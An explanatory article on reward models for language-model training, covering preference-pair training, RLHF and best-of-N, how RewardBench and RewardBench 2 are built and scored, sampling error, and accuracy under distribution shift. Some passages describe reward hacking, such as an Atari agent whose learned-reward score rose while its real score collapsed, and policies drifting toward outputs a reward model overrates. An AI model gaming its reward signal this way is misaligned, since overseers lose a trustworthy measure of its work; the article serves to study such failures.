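# Reward models on unfamiliar reasoning tasks: what RewardBench and similar tests show

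## What a reward model is and how it can fail on unfamiliar tasks

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response to a prompt is, usually with a single number. Companies that build language models use reward models in place of human judges because people cannot grade every answer a model writes during training. Developers make most reward models by retraining an existing language model to score responses.

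Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. They may train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or they may have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use. In each case the reward model scores text that nobody has labelled, so its value depends on how well its judgement carries over from labelled text.

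### From preference pairs to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described a procedure that later work still follows in outline. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on answers that hired labellers had written. Then they asked a labeller to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which response the labeller ranked higher. The better response is usually called "chosen" and the worse "rejected", and the prompt with its two responses is called a preference pair. To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned model, removed the last layer, which normally produces the next word, and trained the network to output one number instead.

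Pairs are not scores, so the fitting needs an assumption that links the two. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that works equally well for rating sports teams. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

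where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller would pick the chosen response. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other response, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31. If the chosen response instead scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.05, and training can reduce it only slightly further. Most of the change to the network therefore comes from pairs that it orders wrongly or barely gets right.

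### Training and selecting with the scores

In RLHF, the language model under training (the "policy", in the field's jargon) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO, and the name will come up again. Left to itself this process can run a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

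$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to one prompt, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. If four solutions to an algebra problem score 0.4, 2.1, 1.7 and −0.3, the user gets the one that scored 2.1, even if its algebra is wrong. Only the order of the scores matters here, while in RLHF the gaps between them matter too, because a larger gap changes the policy more.

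A learned scorer is unnecessary when a simple rule can mark a response right or wrong, as when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program comes with tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that such rules need a reference answer or a specification, and that many of them give no feedback until the end of a solution. So reward models matter most on reasoning problems without an answer key, where it is also hard to check whether their scores are accurate.

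### What the loss leaves undetermined

Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction and loss as scores of 2 and 1. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under the RLHF objective above.

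Raw scores of 5 for a geometry proof and 2 for a piece of code therefore do not show that the proof is the better piece of work, and a rule such as "accept anything above 3" has no basis in the training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, but that fixes one constant for the whole model and does not set the level for each prompt. Because the same network scores every prompt, its scores may well be roughly comparable across prompts, but the loss does not enforce this.

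A more important gap for reasoning is that the loss doesn't measure whether a response is correct. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?", the chosen response reaches 408, and the rejected one reaches 398. The network receives only the two texts and the label. It could lower its loss by doing the multiplication, or by responding to any feature that accompanies correct answers in the training pairs, such as a tidy layout or a confident last line. If tidiness and correctness always go together, a network that multiplies and one that detects tidiness can reach the same loss. The two would rank the responses differently on a test pair in which the tidy answer is wrong.

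Labels based on correctness narrow this gap but don't close it. Liu and colleagues describe scorers that developers train as classifiers to predict whether the final answer is right. A solution that reaches the right number through two cancelling mistakes still counts as correct, and the network can still predict the label from any cue that works.

### Scalar, generative, process and implicit reward models

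The network described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number for each response. Scoring takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the network, but the model gives no written reasoning to explain the score. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) raise a further concern, specific to unfamiliar data, that retraining a text predictor to output a score can distort what it learned in pretraining.

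A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, often after writing out its reasoning, and the tester reads a score or a choice from that text. Some designs ask whether a solution is correct and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. An ordinary chat model can serve as a generative reward model with a suitable prompt and no further training. Writing before deciding lets the model redo a multiplication in the solution, but it may not do so or may get it wrong, and the extra text takes time to generate.

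Process reward models score each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. Some step labels record whether the step is correct, while others record how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from there. The two can differ because a valid step can be part of an approach that fails.

The odd one out has no scoring layer at all. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. They showed that the trained policy nevertheless defines a reward:

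$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. For example, with β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability rose from −45 to −40 in training has a first term of 0.5, and one whose log-probability fell from −48 to −50 has a first term of −0.2. The difference of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% predicted preference for the first answer. The comparison depends on how far training moved each answer's probability relative to the reference model, so a tester needs both models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, include DPO models, scored this way, in RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models.

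### Four ways a test can be unfamiliar

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) describes distribution shift as test examples that lie far from the training set, or in regions where the training set has few examples. For reasoning tasks, that description covers several different situations. A reward model's training pairs might all contain grade-school arithmetic problems in English, with both answers written by the same language model.

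Prompt shift changes the source or wording of the question. A tester can do this to an arithmetic problem without making it harder, for example by translating the problem into French and leaving the two English answers unchanged, or by setting the same sums in an unfamiliar story about cargo ships.

Response shift occurs when the question stays the same but a different language model answers it. Liu and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which tend to write fewer, more structured steps, and Alibaba's Qwen models, which write at greater length. A reward model trained on Qwen's long solutions may misjudge a short Llama solution that is equally correct.

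Under domain shift, a reward model scores work in a subject it wasn't trained on, where the standard for a good step is often different too. For a model trained on mathematics, the shift to physics is fairly small, since physics solutions still consist largely of equations. The shift to history is much larger, because judging whether a treaty caused a famine depends on evidence, and the ability to spot sign errors doesn't help with that.

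A task can also be unfamiliar because it is harder. Problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, share a language and subject with grade-school sums, but their solutions take more steps, and any step can contain a mistake. A reward model that catches an error in a two-line sum may be unable to catch one in a long counting argument.

Liu and colleagues group wording and difficulty together as shifts in the question. It is more useful to separate them because they have different remedies. Training pairs in French may well help with French problems but do nothing for competition problems. Real test sets tend to mix the four kinds of shift. Harder problems draw longer answers, so a test of difficulty usually tests a shift in the responses too, and a new domain changes nearly everything at once. To attribute a drop in accuracy to one cause, the tester has to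 hold the others constant, as LeVine and colleagues did when they translated only the prompts or only the responses.

### Why strong policies make response shift unavoidable

Testers and developers can choose prompts that resemble the training data, but the policy generates the responses, so those may not resemble it.

Any training set can cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses because, as Pan and colleagues note, their number grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 possible sequences of just ten tokens. Every reward model must therefore generalise from the few responses it has seen, which can work tolerably well as long as new responses resemble those in the training set. But RLHF is meant to change the policy's responses, and Pan and colleagues argue that as training proceeds, the policy moves into regions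 where the reward model has to extrapolate.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that a reward model fitted on samples from the starting policy faces a large shift once the trained policy differs much from it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set the goal of a reward model that stays accurate in situations the agent has never visited, and gave an example of one that did not. The researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. This kind of shift is worse than a random change of style, because optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N sampling has the same problem on a smaller scale, since an answer can rank first because it is good or because the reward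 model overrates it.

A policy can also be too strong for the reward model to score reliably before any RLHF takes place. If a weaker model wrote the training pairs, many of the rejected solutions probably contained obvious errors, such as a skipped step or a garbled equation. A stronger policy makes fewer of these errors, so its wrong answers look correct, and it may also reach correct answers by methods that don't appear in the pairs. Anyone who uses last year's reward model to score this year's language model has this problem from the first prompt.

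More data from the old policy would not fully solve the problem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a fitted reward model depends on which policy generated its pairs, even with infinite data. This can happen when preferences are circular. If labellers prefer a short proof to a long one, the long one to a diagram, and the diagram to the short proof, no set of three scores can reproduce all three choices, and the fit will favour the most frequent comparisons. A model that takes both responses together and predicts the preference directly avoids this in the ideal case. With finite data, its accuracy still depends on having training pairs similar to the ones it has to judge.

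The KL penalty is a simple defence against reward model errors on unfamiliar text. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the text on which the reward model is accurate. It also limits how much the policy can change, so a developer who wants a large improvement has to weaken the penalty.

The expensive defence is to keep collecting new labels and retraining the reward model. The 2019 work on fine-tuning from preferences sampled new answers from the policy during training and retrained the reward model 19 times, which proved important for summarisation but unnecessary for simpler style tasks. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat their cycle with comparisons from the current best policy, though most of their data still came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat models in production, describes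 retraining the reward model as each new batch of preference data arrives. Labelling a batch of chat data requires people to say which reply they prefer, whereas labelling hard reasoning problems requires someone who can tell which of two long solutions is wrong. Even then, the retrained reward model lags by one round, because it learns from the last policy's answers and then scores the next policy's.

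## How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are built, scored and read

Until 2024, developers usually tested reward models on held-out pairs from old RLHF datasets. Labellers disagreed so often on those pairs that Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) put the accuracy ceiling at between 60% and 70%. Several newer training sets had no test set. In March 2024, Ai2 released RewardBench, a fixed set of preference pairs with a public leaderboard. RewardBench 2 followed in 2025. Scores from either are easy to misread because the two benchmarks use different formats and researchers average the results in different ways.

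### The first RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four sections, and each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. A fifth section, Prior Sets, pools test pairs from four older datasets. Lambert and colleagues took most of the material from existing tests. The last column of the table below gives the scores of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leading reward model in their paper.

| Section | Prompts | Chosen response against rejected response | ArmoRM (%) |
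|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Better against worse chat answers, from AlpacaEval and MT Bench | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Good answers against near misses, mostly from LLMBar | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals against harmful answers, and useful answers against needless refusals | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct against wrong mathematics and code | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Preferred against less preferred answers in older datasets | 74.3 |

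RewardBench's Reasoning section has 447 mathematics problems and 984 coding problems. For mathematics, RewardBench pairs a human-written reference solution with a wrong solution by a language model, taken from the PRM800K dataset. A reward model could do well on these pairs by distinguishing human text from machine text, without checking the mathematics. The coding pairs cover 164 tasks in each of six programming languages. They are better controlled, because the correct and buggy programs often differ by only one or two tokens.

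A reward model scores the two responses in a pair separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. Within most sections every prompt counts equally, but mathematics and code each make up half of the Reasoning score. A model with 90% on mathematics and 60% on code therefore gets 75%, although it ordered only 69% of the pairs correctly. In the final score, Lambert and colleagues gave Prior Sets half the weight of each other section, citing noise and a lack of clearly defined tasks. Some reward models that did well on Prior Sets had also been trained on other parts of the same datasets.

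ArmoRM's overall score is then

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = \frac{400.35}{4.5} = 88.97,$$

which rounds to the published 89.0. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the same model 90.8, which is the plain average of the first four sections. The 2024 table itself mixes the two averages. Prometheus, a language model trained as a judge, has no Prior Sets score there, and its 75.3 is an average of four sections. Tulu-2-DPO-70B got 76.1 with Prior Sets included and would have got 79.0 without them. Anyone comparing two RewardBench scores a few points apart should first check that both use the same average.

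### How the first benchmark saturated

In 2024, Reasoning had the widest spread of scores of any section, from 35%, well below guessing, to 97%, with models at many levels in between. It separated weak reward models from decent ones but left the best models little room to improve. The 2026 table with ArmoRM's 90.8 lists five reward models with Reasoning scores between 96.5% and 97.6%. Sampling error on a score near 97% is about one point in either direction, so the section can't reliably rank them. Chat scores were close to the maximum from the start, with 18 of the 20 open models that Lambert and colleagues listed scoring above 90%.

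Overall RewardBench scores also rose. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a score of 95.0 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large scalar reward model. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on the benchmark as close to saturation and notes that the benchmark's design favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Leakage may account for part of the rise, since the developers of the Skywork reward models had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Ai2 has stopped updating the original leaderboard.

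### How RewardBench 2 makes right and wrong answers

Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose website lists the paper as *RewardEval*. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that users typed to a chatbot and agreed to share. Earlier benchmarks largely reused prompts from well-known tests of language models, so the team compared its prompts with twenty such tests and made sure that none overlapped.

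New prompts protect against memorisation, but they aren't necessarily out-of-distribution, since a reward model trained on chat data has probably seen many questions of the same kind.

In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The responses come from a pool of 20 language models, except for some that people wrote. The team's methods for verifying the right response differ a good deal between domains.

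Factuality (475 prompts) covers mistaken or invented facts. Some wrong answers contain natural mistakes, while others come from models told to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two judges disagreed. Natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect than inserted ones, but using only natural mistakes would have left fewer items.

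Each of the 160 prompts in Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF) has an added constraint that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". One response satisfies the constraint and three break it. All four come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality roughly equal. Otherwise, the reward model would have to compare a good answer that breaks the constraint with a poor one that satisfies it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

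The Math subset of RewardBench 2 has 183 prompts, ranging from school geometry and physics to university calculus and chemistry. Several language models answered each question five times, and the most common final answer became the reference. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then graded the responses against that reference. Either step can go wrong, so the team checked every item by hand. One item gives a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right response calls it acute and scalene, and the wrong ones call it obtuse. Picking the right response only requires knowing that an obtuse triangle has an angle above 90°, which is much easier than checking a competition proof.

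In the Safety section (450 prompts), a typical item compares one refusal with three responses that answer a harmful request. GPT-4o graded the responses against written rubrics, and people verified every item. Most of the recent language models refused correctly, so the team used weaker models and simple jailbreaks to get bad responses.

Focus (495 prompts) tests whether a reward model prefers responses that stay on topic. A language model rewrote each question slightly, and the answers to the rewritten versions became the wrong responses to the original. For example, the wrong responses to a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 discuss its environmental effects and public opinion. The team checked this method by hand but did not check every item.

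### Best-of-4 accuracy and the Ties score

The measure in those five domains is best-of-4 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the right response above all three wrong ones. Random guessing gives 25%.

The sixth domain, Ties (102 prompts), has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two conditions: every correct answer should outscore every incorrect one, and the gap between the lowest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives three correct colours 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1, and its highest-scored wrong answer gets 3.5. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because the correct answers span 0.9 points and the lowest of them beats the wrong answer by only 0.6. In RLHF, those scores would push the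 policy harder towards the highest-scored colour than away from a mistake.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Precise IF prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. Guessing scores close to zero on Ties, so the overall score from guessing is nearer 21% than 25%. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports an overall score of 22.4 and a Ties score of 5.5 for a reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B, so that model had learned almost nothing the benchmark measures. Scores far below 20 suggest reversed preferences. Malik and colleagues trained deliberately bad reward models as controls, including some on flipped labels, and the worst of them scored 6.1.

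RewardBench 2 tested chat models as judges with two prompts. One asked the model to pick the best of the four responses, and the other asked it to rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Ratings often tied, and a two-way tie for first place earned half a point. RewardBench 2 reports the better of the two results for each model. This gives chat models a slight advantage over scalar reward models, which get only one attempt.

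Later papers have changed the procedure further, so two scores called "RewardBench 2" may not measure the same thing:

- *VERA* (2026) has the judge choose among four responses in four rotated orders and treats Ties as a choice too, without the margin condition. The paper warns that neither its Ties scores nor averages containing them are comparable with the published ones.
- *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties and sets aside 100 items from each remaining domain for developing its method. That leaves 60 Precise IF items and 83 Math items for the test.
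- *EnGRICH* (2026) also drops Ties and turns the other 1,763 items into 5,289 pairwise comparisons.
- *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each item into three comparisons and counts it as correct only if the judge gets all three right.

Splitting each item into three pairwise comparisons, as in RM-OPD, doesn't change a scalar reward model's accuracy, because the right response wins all three exactly when it has the highest score. A generative judge makes each comparison separately, so if it guesses, it gets all three right only 12.5% of the time, half the usual guessing level of 25%.

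### Published scores and the current leaderboard

These are some of the scores that Malik and colleagues published, in percent:

| Model | Math | Precise IF | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
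| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.9 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 42.5 | 69.9 | 96.2 | 93.3 | 74.1 | 73.1 |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to performance on reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chat model, ranks fifth overall but scores 12 points higher in Math than the top-ranked Skywork model, which gets much of its position from its Safety and Focus scores. The Math score is therefore more useful than the overall ranking for choosing a model to judge mathematics answers.

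The introduction to the RewardBench 2 paper states that leading models score below 40% on Precise IF and below 70% on Math. This is easy to misquote, because "leading models" refers to those that led the first RewardBench. Even for them, the claim is approximate: INF-ORM, which scored 95.0 on the first RewardBench, gets 41.9% on Precise IF and 69.9% on Math. The best scores in the paper's table are 66.3% on Precise IF and 89.8% on Math.

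Scores have since risen a little. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced values from the official leaderboard in May 2026, with the Skywork model still at 84.1. The paper's method gives an open chat model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a checklist for each prompt and small programs that check explicit constraints. It scored 85.1 overall, 88.1 on Math and 71.0 on Precise IF. Its one-point lead over Skywork comes entirely from Ties, where it scored 97.3 against 81.2. Averaged over the other five domains, Skywork leads by 84.7 to 82.7. In June, the Skywork model ranked second in the RewardBench 2 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026).

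Methods that rely on checklists can score unevenly across categories. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9 on Precise IF, nearly 18 points above the Skywork model it was compared with, but 72.4 on Safety, where the Skywork model scored 96.7.

A Stanford database page on RewardBench 2 covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated. Its Math section may soon be saturated, though. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B already scores 84.4 on Math without the checklists and programs, and the chat models in the 2025 table are several generations old, so the strongest current ones would probably score above 89.8.

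### Converting between pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy

INF-ORM scored 95.0 on RewardBench but 76.5 on RewardBench 2. Part of that drop is due to the format, since picking the right answer over three wrong ones is harder than picking it over one.

If a reward model prefers the right response to any single wrong one 90% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it ranks the right response above all three wrong ones with probability 0.9³, or 73%. With nine wrong responses, the probability is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The same model therefore scores lower when there are more wrong responses to compare.

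Real errors aren't independent, because all the comparisons for a prompt involve the same correct response. If the reward model underrates that response, perhaps because of an unusual layout, it will probably lose several comparisons at once. Even a model that scores at random, and so wins each comparison half the time, shows this effect. If its comparisons were independent, it would beat all three wrong responses 12.5% of the time, but it does so 25% of the time because each of the four responses is equally likely to score highest.

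Prompts also differ in difficulty. Suppose a reward model wins 99% of comparisons on four fifths of the prompts and 54% on the rest, for a pairwise accuracy of 90%. If comparisons within each prompt are independent, it ranks the correct response above all three wrong ones 81% of the time, and above all nine 73% of the time. The figures of 73% and 39%, which assume an independent 90% chance of winning every comparison, are therefore too low for most real models.

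Some limits hold whatever the correlations are. If pairwise accuracy is $p$ and there are $k$ wrong responses per prompt, the accuracy $a$ against all of them satisfies

$$1 - k(1-p) \;\le\; a \;\le\; p.$$

The lower limit applies when every error falls on a different prompt, and the upper limit applies when a model that loses any comparison on a prompt loses all of them. A pairwise accuracy of 90% therefore corresponds to a best-of-4 accuracy between 70% and 90%. Conversely, Skywork's best-of-4 accuracy of 77.6% on Math means its pairwise accuracy on those items is between 77.6% and 92.5%.

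By the same limits, switching to best-of-4 can lower INF-ORM's score by at most 10 points at a pairwise accuracy of 95%. At least 8.5 of the 18.5 points it lost must therefore have another cause, such as harder items, new domains or the Ties scoring.

### Sampling error

A domain score is a proportion measured on a limited number of prompts. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% margin is roughly

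$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 160 Precise IF prompts and an accuracy of 40%, the 95% margin of error is 7.6 points either way. INF-ORM's 41.9% on Precise IF is therefore compatible with a score of about 34% to 50% on a larger set of similar prompts. On the 60 Precise IF items left in *Beyond Rubrics*, the margin at 40% would be 12.4 points. Skywork's Math score has a margin of about 6 points. Its Focus score has a margin of only about 1 point, because Focus has more prompts and the score is close to 100%.

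The overall score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference between 84.1 and 85.1 is well within it. Roughly nine tenths of the variance comes from Precise IF, Math and Ties, the three small domains. Averaging three runs of a judge, as Weng and colleagues did, reduces the randomness in the judge's answers but not the error from having few prompts.

A tester who has item-level results can compare two models more precisely if both were tested on the same prompts. Suppose one model gets 72 of the 160 Precise IF items right and another gets 64, a difference of 5 points. The margin of error on that difference depends on how many items only one of the models gets right, which the headline scores don't show. If there are 40 such items, and the first model is right on 24 of them, the margin is 7.7 points and the lead could easily be chance. If there are only 12, and the first is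 right on 10, the margin is 4.2 points and the lead probably isn't chance.

These margins cover only how much a score could change by chance if the test used a different sample of similar prompts. They don't account for wrong labels, or for a user's own problems being very different from those in the test.

### What base models and training data contribute

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, varying the base model (the language model they retrained), the preference data and the training settings. They used two preference datasets, the Tulu mix, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, with 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table shows the best reward model's score for several combinations, in percent.

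| Base model | Training data | Overall | Factuality | Math | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 70.5 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 63.7 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 64.5 | 60.6 | 71.6 | 83.4 |
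| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Both | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 86.5 |

Training data clearly affects scores in some domains. Llama 8B scores 16 points higher on Focus and 13 points lower on Factuality when trained on the Skywork mix instead of the Tulu mix. Combining the datasets gave the best average score for every base model on which the team tried both. With Qwen, about half of the gain from combining them came from Ties, where the model scored 87.6 with the combined data, 62.4 with Tulu alone and 56.0 with Skywork alone.

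The base model seems to matter more on Math. The team notes that the 7B Qwen model beats even the 70B Llama model, and attributes this to Qwen's own strength in mathematics, but the lead is only 1.7 points, or three of the 183 problems. The 7B Qwen model's lead over Llama 8B is stronger evidence, at 10 points, or 18 problems, with the same training data. All of these scores are probably slightly too high, because the table shows the best of several runs for each combination.

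Training the base model further before making it a reward model helps overall, but the gains are uneven. With the combined data, a reward model built on the raw Llama 8B scores 64.9 overall, while one built on the Instruct version scores 72.8. The Math score rises only from 61.2 to 61.7. With Qwen, the same change raises the Math score by about 3 points.

The number of passes through the training data matters less. A second pass sometimes helped, although the usual advice is to stop after one to avoid overfitting. In one configuration, the overall score rose from 60.0 after one pass to 63.5 after two, then fell to 61.9 after three.

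Good data and methods can make up for a small base model. The two Skywork models in the earlier table are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but the newer one scores 11 points higher overall and 15 points higher on Math. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports a best score of 53.2 with Qwen3-8B, while Skywork's reward model on the same base scores 78.4.

Training on unsuitable data can also make a judge lose an ability it already had. In *VERA*, further training on general preference data, with no dedicated safety objective, cut an 8B judge's Safety accuracy from 81% to 50%.

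The base model also affects which responses a reward model favours. Malik and colleagues used their reward models to score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, then compared the rankings. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tulu. The preference was slight but persisted when the team separated the reward models by training data. RewardBench 2 draws on many language models partly because a test with answers from a single family would favour reward models built on that family.

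## How far accuracy falls when prompts or responses change

A low benchmark score can mean that a reward model generalises poorly, or just that the test is hard. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gave 24 reward models prompts with four responses in different styles, only one of which suited the request. The best model picked the right response 49.27% of the time. This may be because reward models transfer badly from one user's preferences to another's. The items may also be hard or their labels debatable, in which case a reward model trained on similar prompts might score no better.

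### Separating a hard test from poor generalisation

A tester can measure the drop in accuracy by keeping the reward model fixed, changing one property of the test data, and comparing accuracy on the same items before and after. This works only if the labels are still valid after the change. The tester can also keep the test fixed and compare the reward model's accuracy with that of a reward model trained on data like the test's.

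The second comparison uses results from Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained scalar reward models from Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. People labelled two of the datasets, Arena and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 labelled the third, UltraFeedback. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

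| Trained on | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1 | 54.2 | 66.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4 | 70.4 | 63.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4 | 58.0 | 77.7 |

The model trained on UltraFeedback falls from 77.7% on its own test set to 58.0% on HH-RLHF, a drop of nearly 20 points. But even the model trained on HH-RLHF gets only 70.4% there. So about 7 points of the drop come from a harder or noisier test, and about 12 from the change of training data. On Arena the same model drops 3 points, and none of that is a generalisation failure, because it does as well as the model trained on Arena. (UltraFeedback is about fifteen times larger, which may have helped.)

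Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, turned this comparison into a ratio that they call elicitation:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T},$$

where $S$ is the accuracy of the model trained on other data, and $T$ is the best accuracy the same base model reaches after training on the target data. For UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF the ratio is 58.0/70.4, or 82%. That sounds better than it is, since guessing would already give 50/70.4, or 71%. The denominator can also be too high if training on the target data teaches the model a shortcut that works only there. Clymer and colleagues made cleaned versions of some target sets for this reason.

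*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects, from a large pool of unlabelled prompts and responses, the cases on which two reward models disagree most. This is an efficient way to find errors that a fixed benchmark misses. However, accuracy on these cases is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary data, because the method deliberately picks contentious ones.

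### Translating the prompts or the responses

LeVine and colleagues ran what is still the cleanest experiment that changes one thing at a time. They tested a small scalar reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarise. The original pairs were in English, like the model's training data. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, German or Spanish. The table gives accuracy in percent.

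| Prompts | Responses | French | German | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | – | – | – | 72.3 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| English | Translated | 65.5 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.5 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 64.4 |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. The model's original lead over guessing was 22 points, so translating the responses removed about 30% of it. Accuracy was slightly lower on French summaries of French texts than on French summaries of English texts, and the same held for German and Spanish, so a mismatch between the languages of the prompt and response doesn't explain the drop.

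The fall in accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7% is an average over three languages for English prompts with translated responses. It isn't a general estimate of how much distribution shift lowers accuracy, and the drop when only the prompts change is less than a third as large.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from poor translation. If a summary was preferred for one well-chosen phrase, a clumsy translation can remove that advantage, so the original label no longer holds.

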